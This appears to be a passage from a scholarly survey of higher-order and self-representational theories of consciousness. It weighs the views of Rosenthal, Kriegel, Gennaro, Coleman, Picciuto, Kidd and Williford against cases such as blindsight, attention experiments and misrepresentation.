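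Few people would deny that the patients have experiences, but the damage spares much of the visual cortex. Lau and Brown themselves think first-order states are more plausibly located in visual areas beyond the primary one. A patient who hallucinates a face could then, unlike Cara, have a first-order state that represents a face. Lau and Brown also use "first-order representation" to mean early sensory activity, but by the usual definition, a representation of a face is first-order wherever it occurs in the brain, because it is about a face and not about a mental state. So the syndrome is a problem for Lamme's theory, but it doesn't show that a higher-order thought alone can produce an experience.

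The second kind of evidence comes from experiments on attention by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues. The researchers showed faint striped patterns where people were attending and stronger ones where they were not. They chose the strengths so that people could distinguish patterns equally well in both places, as measured by *d′*, which compares the strength of a signal with how much it fluctuates. People still reported patterns more often in the unattended place, whether or not one was there. In a related task, they also rated the unattended patterns as more visible.

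Rahnev and colleagues explain this by supposing that signals from the unattended place fluctuate more, and that people report a pattern whenever a signal exceeds a fixed threshold. We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the signal averages 0 when there is no pattern. In the attended place a pattern raises the average to 1, and the standard deviation, a measure of fluctuation, is 1. In the unattended place a pattern raises the average to 2, and the standard deviation is 2. Then *d′* is 1 in both places, since 1 ÷ 1 = 2 ÷ 2. If the threshold is 1.5 and the signals follow a normal distribution, people would report a pattern this often:

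| | Attended place | Unattended place |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 31% | 60% |
| No pattern | 7% | 23% |

Lau and Brown infer that experience can be richer than the first-order states alone would support. The effect persisted even when the experimenters told people after each trial whether they had answered correctly, and Lau and Brown cite this against the objection that attention changes only people's readiness to report a pattern. A better objection is that when an unattended signal exceeds the threshold, it is strong on that trial, whatever *d′* may be over many trials, so a first-order theorist can say that the experience depends on the signal's strength at that moment. Lau and Brown also count setting the threshold as a higher-order process, because it takes account of the properties of first-order signals. Even if they are right, setting a threshold is very different from having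 the thought "I am seeing green".

The third kind of evidence comes from everyday life. The edges of our vision seem fairly colourful and detailed, although the eye supplies much less information about colour and detail there than at the centre. Lau and Brown regard this as their least decisive case because it relies on introspection. People may simply expect to see detail wherever they look, or the visual system may fill in the colours, in which case people would have a first-order state after all. Lau and Brown doubt that the visual system could fill in the colours during a brief glance at an unfamiliar scene. Brown and colleagues later set out to answer several objections, including some about the edges of vision.

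Weisberg and Rosenthal emphasize a different phenomenon, change blindness, in which people fail to notice a large change in something they are looking at. Suppose a tomato in a picture turns from red to green, and a viewer still thinks she is seeing red, although tests show that her visual system has registered green. She seems to be like Ben with the colours reversed. Weisberg and Rosenthal cite experiments in which people's visual systems registered a change they were not aware of, and consider this compelling evidence that such errors occur.

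Dretske's view of his two patterns of spots suggests another explanation. Perhaps the viewer consciously sees green but doesn't notice that the colour has changed, and says "red" because she remembers the earlier picture. Or her visual system might represent both colours for a while, in different areas, so that her thought accurately describes a perception of red she still has. To show that she is like Ben, experimenters would have to show that her visual system has registered green and that no first-order representation of red remains.

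## Quotational theories

Quotational theories put a perception inside the higher-order thought about it, so that the thought picks out the perception as a quotation picks out a word. Ben could mistake his perception of red for a perception of green only if his higher-order thought contained something that stands for green, which these theories leave out.

### Picking out a thing by containing it

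"Tomatoes are red" is about tomatoes, whereas "'Tomatoes' has eight letters" is about a word. Because a quotation contains the word it is about, a journalist can quote a Hungarian word correctly without understanding it.

Strictly speaking, the second sentence contains only one instance of the word. Philosophers call a particular instance a token and the general word a type. An ordinary quotation uses one token to stand for a type, or for a token that someone else produced, so it can be wrong. Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, imagines reporting what a woman named Florence shouted in a quarrel. He could write down her words, play a recording or ask her to repeat them. With a time machine, he could return to the quarrel and say "She said this" just before she shouted. Her shout would then complete his sentence, so he couldn't misquote her.

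An object can also be part of a sentence. Coleman borrows an example from Kriegel in which someone has painted "under construction" on a bridge. The bridge is the subject of the sentence, and the painted words are the predicate. Philosophers call this a display sentence. It can't be about the wrong bridge, but it can still be false if construction has finished.

Quotation offers a way around the causal obstacle, because a quotation can pick out a word it contains without being caused by that word. However, a thought has no readers, so a quotational theory has to explain how one mental state could quote another with nobody to interpret it.

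### Kobes's requirement

In *Telic higher-order thoughts and Moore's paradox* (1995), Bernard Kobes required a conscious first-order state to be part of the higher-order thought about it. In the passage that Kriegel quotes, Kobes applies this requirement to the state only "at the time that it is conscious". So the woman's perception of the tomato could exist before it became part of the thought, and could continue after the thought ended.

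Kriegel rejects this arrangement because the awareness seems to him to lie inside the experience, though he allows that Kobes's arrangement might fit introspection. But experience may not reveal either arrangement. Coleman distinguishes what a person experiences from the state that makes the experience possible, and argues that the state can have separable parts even if the experience doesn't feel as though it has them. The woman may notice that she is aware of seeing the tomato without being able to tell which of two brain states contains the other.

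Kriegel also objects that our conscious life would take place on "the second floor", because the overall conscious state would be second-order. This seems to misdescribe the view. In Kriegel's own formulation, the conscious state is the contained one, which is about a tomato. The thought that contains it is second-order, but so is the separate thought in Rosenthal's theory. The objection has more force against views like Vincent Picciuto's, which hold that the whole thought is the conscious state.

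### Picciuto's quotational concepts

Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, took the idea of quotation from a debate about whether everything is physical. Frank Jackson had imagined Mary, an expert on colour vision who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something that her science left out. Some philosophers reply that she has only gained a new way of thinking about a physical state, by means of a special concept of the experience. In 2002 David Papineau proposed that such a concept has this structure:

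*THE EXPERIENCE: "…"*

The experience itself, or an imagined version of it, fills the gap in the concept. Mary couldn't form the concept of red inside the room because she had nothing to fill it with. Papineau later adopted a different account.

Papineau had assumed that the experience was already conscious. Picciuto sees no reason for this limit. If the mind can quote conscious perceptions, he argues, it can presumably quote unconscious ones too, and he proposes that quoting them is what makes them conscious. He replaces "THE EXPERIENCE" with "THE STATE" or "THIS STATE". For the woman in the kitchen, the process is roughly this:

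1. The tomato causes an unconscious perception of red.
2. Her mind applies a quotational concept to that perception.
3. The resulting thought contains the perception and represents it as a state she is in.
4. The whole thought is her conscious state.

She doesn't have to put any of this into words, because her mind may treat any state it receives as her own. If she introspects, a further thought quotes the whole first thought. Picciuto's slogan for the theory, in the 2014 thesis *Consciousness and Mental Quotation*, is "to be conscious is to be mentally quoted".

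Kriegel's integration joins a perception to an existing representation of it. In Picciuto's theory, the mind has no representation of the perception until it quotes the perception, so no earlier representation could fail to match it. But his argument for unconscious quotation is weak, because the mind may be able to quote only what is already conscious, just as a camera that works in daylight may not work in the dark.

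### Coleman's frames

Coleman arrives at quotation through a complaint about HOT theory. *The merits of higher-order thought theories* (Coleman 2018) illustrates the complaint with a purple canvas in a gallery. A tiny camera films the canvas, and a projector casts a lifelike hologram of the canvas over it. A visitor thinks she is looking at the canvas. That night someone steals the canvas, but the projector keeps showing the stored image, and when she returns the next day she notices no difference. She now sees only the hologram. Coleman infers that she saw only the hologram on the first day too, since she saw the same thing both times.

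He thinks the same is true of Ann, who perceives green and has an accurate thought about her perception. According to Rosenthal, if the perception vanished and the thought remained, her experience would stay the same. Coleman concludes that Ann was never really conscious of her perception, because the thought screened it off. He raises the same objection to Kriegel's 2009 theory, in which M\* determines what the experience is like.

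This argument doesn't establish its conclusion. If a surgeon could stimulate the woman's optic nerve so precisely that she noticed nothing when someone took the tomato away, it wouldn't follow that she hadn't seen the tomato before. She had seen it because it had caused her experience in the normal way, and Rosenthal can explain Ann's awareness of her perception similarly. The hologram is different because it is an extra object that the visitor sees instead of the canvas. Ann's thought is unconscious, so she isn't aware of it instead of her perception.

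Even so, one might prefer a theory in which the perception itself contributes to the experience. Coleman proposes that the higher-order thought is only a frame with a slot in it:

*This state is present: "…"*

The woman's perception of red fills the slot. The frame has no content about colour, and Coleman denies that it represents the perception, because a state that is already there doesn't need anything to stand for it. He compares the frame to a picture frame, which displays whatever picture is inside it and can't display one that is elsewhere. He calls the relation between the frame and the perception "embedding". Each can exist without the other, but the woman has a conscious experience only while the frame embeds the perception, so together they form a complex.

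Coleman thus rejects the third step of the standard argument, that being aware of something means representing it. If he is right, one part of a complex state can make a person aware of another part. But this doesn't explain how a state could represent itself, because nothing in his theory represents a mental state.

### Where the two theories disagree

Coleman considers his theory only superficially similar to Picciuto's.

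| | Picciuto | Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| How the thought relates to the perception | It refers to the perception and represents it as the subject's own | It displays the perception without referring to it |
| What is conscious | The whole thought | The perception in the slot |
| Whether the thought needs concepts | Yes | Perhaps not, since a mental pointer might be enough |
| What quoting does to the perception | It "displays or activates" the perception | It leaves the perception unchanged |
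| Whether the thought literally contains the perception | Perhaps only metaphorically | Yes, as a proper part |

Coleman argues that Picciuto's answer in the second row leads to a regress. If the whole thought is conscious, so is its "THIS STATE" part. According to Picciuto's slogan, a second thought must then quote that part. If the second thought is conscious throughout, a third must quote its "THIS STATE" part, and so on.

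Picciuto could reply that a conscious whole can have unconscious parts. But his slogan implies that the whole thought isn't conscious either, because nothing quotes it until the woman introspects. He could more simply agree with Coleman that only the perception is conscious, which would also answer Kriegel's objection about the second floor.

Coleman's answer in the first row also has a problem. According to the transitivity principle, the woman is aware of *being in* her conscious state, but "This state is present" doesn't mention her, so it leaves out whose state it is. Coleman could reply that the frame embeds only states in the woman's own head. That would explain why she is never wrong about whose state it is, but not why the state seems to be hers. Picciuto's version at least represents the state as hers.

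### Ben and Cara again

In Neander's case, Ben perceives red but has the thought "I am seeing green". On Picciuto's theory, the thought that makes Ben's perception conscious consists of "THIS STATE" and the perception of red. Nothing in that thought represents green, so Ben experiences red. Picciuto concludes that a mismatch between the thought and the perception is impossible. Coleman agrees, because on his theory the quoted state supplies all the colour.

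Cara has a higher-order thought but no perception. On Picciuto's theory, her mind can't form a quotational thought without a state to put in it. Coleman says that a frame with no state in it isn't a genuine thought and couldn't make Cara aware of anything, because awareness has to be of something. Someone who hallucinates a tomato, by contrast, has a sensory state for the frame to embed, even though there is no tomato.

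These verdicts fit together better than Kriegel's. According to him, Ben's experience of green depended on a perception that contributed nothing to its colour. On the quotational theories, the perception supplies the colour, so we should expect the experience to end when the perception does. These theories can also explain why the blindsight patient who believes the neurologist still doesn't consciously see the tomato. Her thought describes her perception but doesn't contain it. Rosenthal has to use his separate condition about inference and testimony to exclude her thought.

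Coleman considers the objection that quotation doesn't guarantee any of this. Someone can point at Beyoncé and lie about what she said, and the quotation is about an utterance that never took place. So he seems to rule out Cara only by stipulating that the quoted state must be present, although he criticizes Gennaro for adding a condition just to secure the right result. He replies that he models consciousness on display sentences, and nobody can display what isn't there. This is a fair point about what display is, but it doesn't show that brains display perceptions this way. If someone like Cara really had an experience, the theory would be false.

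### Mistakes that quotation allows

The mind might quote the wrong state. Suppose Ben looks at a red tomato while imagining a green one, and his mind quotes the mental image instead of the perception. Picciuto allows an imagined state to fill the gap, so "THIS STATE" doesn't reveal whether Ben is seeing or imagining. Ben now experiences green and, because he is looking at a tomato, says he is seeing green. The quotation is still accurate, because it contains a real state that represents green. A newspaper can make a similar mistake by printing one witness's exact words in place of another's.

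Like Neander's Ben, this Ben perceives red and reports green. Quotational theories rule out only a Ben whose thought attributes green to the perception it quotes. So finding someone who perceives red and sincerely reports green would not refute these theories unless experimenters could also show that no other state in that person represented green.

Empty quotation might also affect other parts of the mind, even if the empty frame produced no experience. Cara might then feel inclined to say that something was there without being able to say what. Coleman suggests that meditators who claim to experience nothingness have a very diffuse sense of themselves or of the universe. He prefers this to explaining their reports by an empty frame because he thinks an experience of literally nothing would not be an experience.

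Misclassification is more common. A frame might describe the state inside it falsely, just as the words on the bridge can be false of the bridge. Coleman imagines a frame that reads "The qualitative opposite of this state is here" and contains a perception of red. He thinks it might produce a false belief but wouldn't make anyone see green. Similarly, a sign beside a chasm that reads "The geographical opposite of this is here" doesn't make anyone see a mountain. This is convincing if frames can't contribute colour to an experience. But Rosenthal thinks that a higher-order thought determines which colour a person experiences, so the example doesn't settle their disagreement.

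Coleman and Picciuto both accept that people make mistakes about their sensations. Coleman places the mistake in a thought that follows an accurate quotation. In Coleman's example, a dental patient feels the cold of the needle and, because he expects pain, briefly classifies the feeling as pain. Picciuto places such mistakes before the quotation. A person who expects cola and unknowingly sips orange juice may find a pleasant taste unpleasant because her mind has misclassified it before it becomes conscious.

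The two accounts seem to disagree about what the dental patient feels. On Coleman's account, he feels cold but reacts as though he felt pain. On Picciuto's, his expectation has already altered the sensation by the time his mind quotes it, so presumably he feels something like pain. Since a quotational theorist can say that a mistake occurs either before or after the mind quotes the sensation, a strange report by itself is unlikely to count against the theory.

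Wine tasting raises a related problem. Rosenthal and Gennaro explain a trained taster's experience using new concepts, which Coleman's frame can't supply. He therefore has to put those concepts in the taste perception itself. He thinks this is possible but leaves the account for another occasion.

### What physically counts as quoting

Rosenthal replied to Coleman's 2018 paper in the same journal issue. In *Misrepresentation and mental appearance*, he argues that mental quotation "cannot be understood in any way that helps with the objection". Coleman grants that philosophers need to say more about what mental quotation is and how a brain could carry it out.

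A sentence can contain a word without quoting it. "Tomatoes are red" contains the word "tomatoes" but isn't about that word. A thought might likewise contain a perception without being about the perception. For example, when someone looking at a tomato thinks "That is ripe", their perception may be the part of the thought that picks out the tomato.

An unconscious thought could perhaps have the same structure. The blindsight patient might unconsciously think "That is within reach", with her perception as a part of the thought, and this could guide her hand while the perception stayed unconscious. Coleman can reply that this thought *uses* the perception instead of quoting it. But his own frames are normally unconscious too, so he needs to explain why being inside a frame would make a perception conscious when being part of this thought would not.

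In print, quotation marks show the difference between using a word and quoting it. Coleman points out that italics or a change of voice can also show this, and suggests that the difference depends on how the speaker uses the word rather than on a convention about marks. But there is no speaker inside the head to use a perception, so he proposes that some unconscious states have the function of embedding sensory states and displaying them to the rest of the mind. He admits that he can't yet describe this function in detail.

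Coleman is also tempted to locate the frame in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which would embed the visual cortex's activity through the nerve fibres connecting the two areas. But the prefrontal cortex doesn't surround the visual cortex as a frame surrounds a picture, and a HOT theorist can posit the same activity and fibres while holding that the visual activity merely causes the prefrontal activity. If the prefrontal cortex reproduced the visual pattern, the copy could be inaccurate. Accuracy is guaranteed only if the visual activity itself is part of the thought.

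Picciuto accepts that there may be no such enclosure in the brain. A writer can quote a word without enclosing it, by underlining it. He says the connection must be strong enough to make the perception a constituent of the thought. But he needed to explain what makes it a constituent. He can't simply borrow Kriegel's answer, synchrony, because he objects that synchrony could join a perception of a circle to a thought that represents it as a perception of a square. Quotation prevents this only if the thought has no content of its own about shapes or colours.

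Coleman compares his theory to science fiction, in which a writer can distinguish a teleporter from a train by what each does, without describing the teleporter's machinery. The comparison is useful if embedding has a distinctive effect, and it may have one. Suppose experimenters could change the woman's visual activity so that it represented green instead of red, while everything in her prefrontal cortex stayed the same. Coleman would expect her experience to change from red to green. Rosenthal and the later Kriegel would expect it to stay red, assuming that the prefrontal activity was a higher-order representation of red. The experiment would be very difficult because changing the visual activity would normally change the prefrontal activity too.

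### Why containment should produce awareness

Even if we knew which brain states quoted which, we could still ask why quoting a perception makes a person aware of it. The journalist quotes the Hungarian word accurately but doesn't know what it means. Similarly, a thought could contain a perception of red without making its subject aware of red. Coleman's frame can't supply the missing understanding, because he has removed from it everything that could misdescribe the perception.

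Coleman considers a related objection, that a quotation works only for someone who is already aware of the quoted words, so quotation can't explain awareness. He replies with two precedents. Many philosophers used to think that only conscious minds could represent, but cognitive science made progress by assuming that unconscious states can represent. And when Newton proposed that bodies attract each other, critics accused him of treating matter as though it had purposes. Coleman adds that if consciousness consists in mental quotation, it will naturally be hard to imagine mental quotation without consciousness.

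Coleman is right that critics can't assume that quotation needs a conscious audience. But Newton's law specified how strongly any two bodies attract each other, so astronomers could test it without settling what gravity was. Coleman has no comparable law of mental quotation, so the precedents show only that his proposal is worth considering.

He also says that a state can be on display without an audience. On his view, a perception becomes available for speech and planning *because* the frame displays it, so display can't simply be availability. This distinguishes his theory from global workspace theory, but it leaves unclear what display is. A thought can contain a perception without quoting it, so display must be more than containment. If Coleman defined display as making a perception available to the rest of the mind, it would be easier to understand, but a workspace theorist could then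 explain the woman's experience by that availability, without the frame.

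## Whether part-whole theories reduce to higher-order thought theory

According to Woolley, Rosenthal regards his dispute with Gennaro as terminological. This charge is easiest to state against a theory that treats the conscious state as a mere sum of its parts. Suppose consciousness requires only a first-order state and a suitable thought about it. When the woman in the kitchen has both, a HOT theorist calls her perception of the tomato conscious, whereas a sum theorist calls the perception and the thought together the conscious state. The sum exists whenever its parts do, so the two theorists agree about who is conscious, when, and of what, and disagree only about which item to call the conscious state.

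Similarly, two people watching a hermit crab could agree about everything it does, though only one of them counts its borrowed shell as part of the crab. They would disagree about how much the crab weighs, but weighing it with and without the shell wouldn't settle whether the shell is part of it.

Sum theorists do disagree with some HOT theorists, such as Rosenthal. He counts Cara as conscious although she has no visual perception, and a sum theorist can't. Woolley classifies Rosenthal's theory as non-relational because it doesn't require the first-order state to exist. Relational HOT theories do require it, so a relational HOT theorist can also deny that Cara is conscious, without counting the higher-order thought as part of anything. Her case may therefore help us choose between two kinds of HOT theory, but it gives us no reason to combine the states.

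The charge threatens some part-whole theories more than others. It applies fully to Gennaro's theory if the whole he describes is only the sum of its parts. Quotational theorists can avoid it because they disagree with Rosenthal about what Ben experiences when he perceives red but thinks he is seeing green. Van Gulick posits no additional thought, so his theory is more likely to reduce to workspace theory than to HOT theory. Indirect representation would also distinguish a theory from HOT theory, since M\* would represent a whole that includes M\*, but Phillips's objections make it doubtful that M\* does this. Kriegel relies mainly on integration to distinguish his theory from HOT theory.

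### The reflective blindsighter

Because Kriegel requires the two states to be integrated, he has a real disagreement with Rosenthal about cases in which they are not, though nobody has yet decoupled the states to test it. For now, he appeals to his version of Siewert's blindsight patient, who forms a judgement about her unconscious perception. According to Kriegel, the perception stays unconscious because it is not integrated with the judgement.

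A HOT theorist can answer that the blindsight patient's judgement about her perception is not a suitable higher-order thought. She presumably knows about the perception because a doctor explained blindsight to her, or because her guesses keep being right. In either case she has consciously inferred that she has the perception, and Rosenthal excludes thoughts that seem to their subject to rest on inference.

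A sum theorist can give the same answer, so the case doesn't even show that complexes are better than sums. Kriegel seems to overlook this because his definitions change. When he introduces the arrangement in which one part represents another, he requires M\* to be an "appropriate" representation of M◊. But the sum theory he tests against the blindsighter requires only that M\* represent M◊, which makes it weaker than any HOT theory Rosenthal would accept.

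We can change the case to avoid this answer. Suppose the thought "I am seeing something red" comes to the patient without her inferring it from anything, as someone may suddenly feel that another person is in the room. Rosenthal seems to have to say that she now experiences red. It is at least as natural to say that she has a hunch about her own mind and experiences nothing in her blind region.

Rosenthal might reply that such a hunch represents her only as registering red, not as having a perception with a particular visual quality. Even if his reply fails, the case doesn't show that integration is what she lacks. Coleman could say instead that her thought doesn't contain her perception, and a workspace theorist could say that her perception isn't available to the rest of her mind.

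### Immediate awareness

Kriegel's next argument concerns how people are aware of their conscious states. A man who has been sleeping lightly and getting little work done might infer that he is anxious about something, and he might in fact be anxious about a dinner with his in-laws. His inference makes him aware of his anxiety but doesn't make the anxiety conscious. Kriegel suggests that awareness makes a state conscious only if the awareness is immediate, and the man's awareness depends on reflection and inference.

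He argues that HOT theory can't account for this immediacy, because a causal process leads from the woman's perception to her thought about it. Rosenthal replies that her awareness only has to seem unmediated. The anxious man's awareness doesn't seem unmediated, because he notices his inference, so Rosenthal requires that the higher-order thought not result from a conscious inference.

Kriegel thinks this requirement excludes nothing:

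1. A conscious inference can start only from a conscious state.
2. On HOT theory, a perception is unconscious until there is a suitable thought about it.
3. So no process that leads from an unconscious perception to the first thought about it is a conscious inference.
4. So every such thought passes Rosenthal's test.

He then considers two ways to repair the test. Rosenthal could say that awareness is immediate when it does *not* come from the state it is about, but this would get things "exactly backwards". Or he could say that awareness is immediate when it does come from that state. But someone can consciously infer that she is in a state that is already conscious, and this awareness would not seem immediate.

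A simpler repair is to exclude thoughts based on a conscious inference from *anything*. The anxious man's inference starts from his light sleep and unproductive days, not from his anxiety. Kriegel mentions a woman who learns from her therapist that she is angry with her mother, and he points out that she infers this from what the therapist said. Rosenthal can exclude both cases because both people rely on conscious inferences. Kriegel claims that Rosenthal can't say this, but only because Kriegel assumes that the inference would have to start from the unconscious state itself. Rosenthal has no reason to accept that assumption.

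Kobes raised a different problem for Rosenthal, which Kriegel reports in a footnote. Suppose surgery or training made the woman aware of the hidden process that produces her thought. Her awareness of her perception might then seem mediated, and Rosenthal would have to say that the perception had stopped being conscious. Kobes finds this incredible. Rosenthal can reply that knowing about a process needn't make its result seem indirect. An optician knows how light from a tomato reaches her retina, but the tomato still seems simply there in front of her. The reply is less convincing if the woman observes every step as it happens, though it's hard to know how her awareness would then seem to her.

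Even if Rosenthal's reply failed, a process would still lead from M◊ to M\*, despite Kriegel's point that M doesn't exist before M\*. Similarly, the first writer in an exchange of letters may wait a month for a reply, even though the exchange doesn't exist until someone has replied.

A HOT theorist can also make Kriegel's point in HOT terms. The woman's perception isn't *conscious* until her thought has formed, so she never has a conscious perception that she isn't yet aware of. Kriegel quotes Rosenthal's remark that one could guarantee immediacy by making the awareness internal to the state, and treats it as an admission that part-whole theories don't face the problem. But Rosenthal says that one could "just" stipulate this, which sounds more like a complaint.

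Indirect representation makes the problem worse for Kriegel. If M\* represents M by representing M◊, the woman is aware of her whole conscious state only through one of its parts. She could be aware of the part and the whole at the same time, but this is an odd example of immediate awareness.

### What difference consciousness makes

Kriegel also argues that HOT theory implies that consciousness has no effects, adapting an older worry about mental content. Many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, but causes seem to act locally. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, whether the coin came from the mint or from a forger. If only a state's intrinsic properties give it causal powers, what the state is about may make no difference to what it causes.

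On HOT theory, whether a perception is conscious depends on its relation to something outside it, just as whether a coin is genuine does. So the woman's perception should have the same effects whether or not it is conscious. Kriegel suspects that people overlook this because they imagine the higher-order thought acting on the perception and changing it. But HOT theorists claim only that being conscious *consists in* being the object of a suitable thought. Rosenthal has said that people overestimate how much consciousness contributes to what a state does, particularly in planning and reasoning. Kriegel replies that this concedes too little, because the argument implies that consciousness contributes nothing.

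He thinks part-whole theories avoid the problem because a relation to one's own part is not extrinsic. A woman has an arm because she is related to it, but the arm is part of her. Similarly, M needs nothing outside itself to have one part that represents another.

But a higher-order thought theorist can claim the same powers for the pair of states, as in the example of the woman who took a tomato to the window. If integration gives M new powers, the theorist can add the interaction between the two states to her account of what they do.

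We can also ask what difference consciousness makes to the woman's *perception*, M◊. Belonging to M is extrinsic to M◊, just as being the object of a separate thought is. So if extrinsic properties do nothing, being part of a conscious state adds no more to M◊'s powers than being the object of Rosenthal's higher-order thought does. Kriegel can say that integration changes M◊ itself, but he would then be appealing to an effect of the integration, not to the fact that M◊ is a part.

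It isn't clear that consciousness is intrinsic to M. M has to contain a *representation* of M◊, and on some naturalistic accounts, what a state represents depends on its history, for example on what evolution selected states of that type to do. Those past events lie outside M and don't overlap it, so by Kriegel's own definition the property of being conscious would be extrinsic. To avoid this, he would need an account of representation based only on what happens inside M. Or he could say that extrinsic properties can matter after all, as many philosophers have tried to show in the case of content. One common proposal is that content helps explain behaviour in psychology even if it has no causal powers, and Rosenthal could say the same about consciousness.

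### Is there a reason to leave HOT theory?

Woolley argues that neither Gennaro nor Kriegel gives a sufficient reason to abandon Rosenthal's theory, but he doesn't claim that Rosenthal's theory is better than theirs.

Rosenthal has argued that if consciousness were intrinsic, it would be simple and unanalysable, and we could never learn more about it. Gennaro replies that this is a false dilemma, because a state may have consciousness as an intrinsic property and still have an internal structure. Gennaro seems to be right, but the structure he describes consists of a first-order state and a thought about it, which are the same elements Rosenthal uses to analyse consciousness.

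Gennaro requires the concepts in the two parts to match at least partially, and Woolley thinks he needs this requirement to make the dispute more than terminological. Gennaro uses it to answer the problem of the rock, since a rock contains no concepts and so can't match a thought, even if it is lodged in someone's head. He also uses it to rule out people like Ben and Cara. Woolley objects that Gennaro never explains why consciousness requires a match. Feedback between the parts might explain why, but Gennaro would have to show that it does.

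The requirement may also be too loose for Gennaro's purpose. According to Woolley, Gennaro allows the unconscious state only low-level concepts such as OBJECT and COLOUR. When someone looks at a strawberry, STRAWBERRY and REDDISH match these concepts because strawberries are objects and reddish is a colour. But BANANA and YELLOW match them equally well. So a person could look at a strawberry, have a higher-order thought about seeing a banana, and still satisfy the requirement. Gennaro could demand a closer match, but the unconscious state would then need more specific concepts than this account gives it.

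Woolley's own suggestion about the rock is less successful. He proposes that higher-order thoughts might be able to represent only things in the thinker's brain. But someone can think about a tumour in her own brain without making it conscious. Kriegel makes a similar point about a person's skin. A HOT theorist does better with Rosenthal's answer, that the thought confers nothing on its object.

Woolley also concludes that Kriegel's theory is vulnerable to the objections Kriegel raises against HOT theory. The arguments about immediacy and causal powers support this conclusion. But Woolley also sets out another argument from Kriegel's 2009 book. Kriegel claims that every conscious state is the object of a *conscious* representation. If another state did the representing, it would have to be conscious too, and the regress that Rosenthal stops with an unconscious thought would return. Kriegel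 concludes that conscious states must represent themselves.

If the premise is true, it is a reason to reject both HOT theory and a part-whole theory on which M\* represents only M◊. Nothing represents M\* on that part-whole theory, so by Kriegel's standard M\* is not conscious. The argument supports the literal self-representation that part-whole theorists wanted to avoid, unless M\* can indirectly represent the whole state.

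### Dependence and self-knowledge

In *The idols of inner-sense*, Kidd (2014) proposes a different way to separate the theories. He uses "inner sense" for whatever capacity makes people aware of their own mental states, and argues that each side has a mistaken picture of it. Self-representation theorists tend to think that inner sense is infallible, while HOT theorists tend to think that it is as fallible as ordinary perception and that further evidence could always overturn judgements based on it. Kidd calls these pictures idols, the philosopher Max Scheler's term for natural tendencies towards error.

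With M◊ for the first-order state, as before, the theories differ about when a person is conscious:

- On HOT theory, she is conscious if and only if (a) she has a representation, M\*, of herself as being in M◊.
- On the traditional self-representation theory, she also has to satisfy two further conditions: (b) she really is in M◊, and (c) M\* depends on M◊.
- On Kidd's own "disjunctive" theory, she has to satisfy (a), together with either (b) and (c) or a different condition: (d) she is not in M◊, but it merely seems to her that she is.

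"Depends" here means that M\* couldn't exist without M◊ in any possible world. Kidd thinks a self-representation theorist needs this necessary connection in order to disagree with HOT theory.

This is awkward for part-whole theorists, who divided the state so that M◊ could cause M\*. If M\* depends on M◊ in Kidd's sense, the two are arguably not distinct enough for M◊ to cause M\*, and the causal obstacle returns. If M\* doesn't depend on M◊, a part-whole theory is a version of HOT theory by Kidd's test, however firmly the parts are integrated. Kriegel could reject the test and insist that integration is enough to distinguish the two theories.

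Kidd bases the case for dependence on self-knowledge. Students find it easy to wonder whether a powerful deceiver, like the one Descartes imagined, is giving them false beliefs about the world, but much harder to believe that they are wrong about *all* their current experiences. Also, if someone asks the woman how she knows she has a headache, she can only say that she has one. We accept this answer, though we wouldn't accept "because he is on holiday" as an answer to how she knows the president is on holiday.

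Kidd argues that HOT theory makes this hard to justify. A higher-order thought could be the same whether or not the state it describes exists, so nothing in the woman's awareness guarantees its accuracy, and all her beliefs about her current experiences could be false. If her awareness depends on the experience, it can't be false in this way.

In his earlier paper on infallible self-representation, Kidd ruled out people like Ben and Cara, but he now accepts that inner sense can go wrong. He finds the example of dental fear persuasive, and he cites evidence that some anaesthetics stop people from being aware of pain by acting on higher brain regions, while pain activity in lower regions stays the same. To reconcile these errors with dependence, he borrows an idea about perception. Someone who sees a lemon and someone who sees soap carved to look like one may be in different kinds of state,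 even though neither can tell the difference. Similarly, when inner sense succeeds, it produces an awareness that depends on its object, but when it fails, it produces a different kind of state that may feel the same.

A HOT theorist could reply that our confidence about our own experiences is a widespread mistake. Kidd quotes Rosenthal's view that common-sense intuitions are "data, not self-evident truths". Kidd answers that if one theory vindicates the intuition and another has to explain it away, the burden of proof falls on the second theory.

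But his theory may not vindicate the intuition either. The person looking at the lemon can't tell that it isn't soap, so a sceptic can ask how she knows it is a lemon. The sceptic can also ask how the woman knows that her inner sense is working. If it is working, her awareness must be accurate, but she can't tell from her awareness alone whether it is working.

Allowing for errors also brings Kidd very close to Rosenthal. By condition (d), Cara is conscious. Kidd's formula excludes only someone who is in M◊ but whose awareness of M◊ doesn't depend on it, and when he restates the theory he seems to include that person too. If so, he and Rosenthal agree about who is conscious in every case. They still have a substantive disagreement about whether M\* could exist without M◊, but they no longer disagree about what makes a person conscious.

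### From self-representation to acquaintance

Other philosophers think the problem is trying to explain the awareness by representation at all. Giustina and Levine have moved toward this view, and Williford, in *Representationalisms, Subjective Character, and Self-Acquaintance*, argues that the best version of self-representationalism leads to it.

Williford agrees with Kriegel that conscious episodes always involve awareness of themselves. Given this, he prefers self-representation to HOT theory because of cases like Cara's. If a thought literally makes its object conscious, Cara's thought gives a property to a perception that doesn't exist. Otherwise, the thought's content must account for consciousness by itself, and HOT theory resembles first-order theories, on which a state is conscious partly because of what it represents. A state that represents itself always has an existing object.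 Williford thinks Gennaro's theory and others like it solve the problem only by adding inelegant complications, so he sees no need to divide the state into parts.

But Williford doesn't think that self-representation explains consciousness. The philosopher Ruth Millikan says that when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the splash represents, among other things, the time at which it occurs. Nobody infers that the splash is conscious. As far as the theory of representation goes, Williford sees no obvious reason why representing itself should make a state conscious when representing something else, such as a dog, doesn't.

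Accounts on which content depends on history also face the Swampman problem. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an atom-for-atom duplicate of the woman in the kitchen. The duplicate has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on these accounts her states represent nothing. If consciousness consists in representation, she isn't conscious. Williford finds it absurd that whether someone is conscious could depend on how her atoms came to be arranged. He knows there are replies, but he counts the need for them against a theory. Dividing the state doesn't help, because M\* would also need a history to represent M◊.

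A self-representation theorist could instead treat the relevant kind of representation as basic and leave it unexplained. Williford objects that people can represent things that don't exist. For example, perhaps nothing really has the colours we seem to see. If the woman were aware of her own experience only by representing it, her evidence that she was having an experience would be no better than her evidence for those colours. It might merely appear to her that things appear to her, which Williford regards as absurd.

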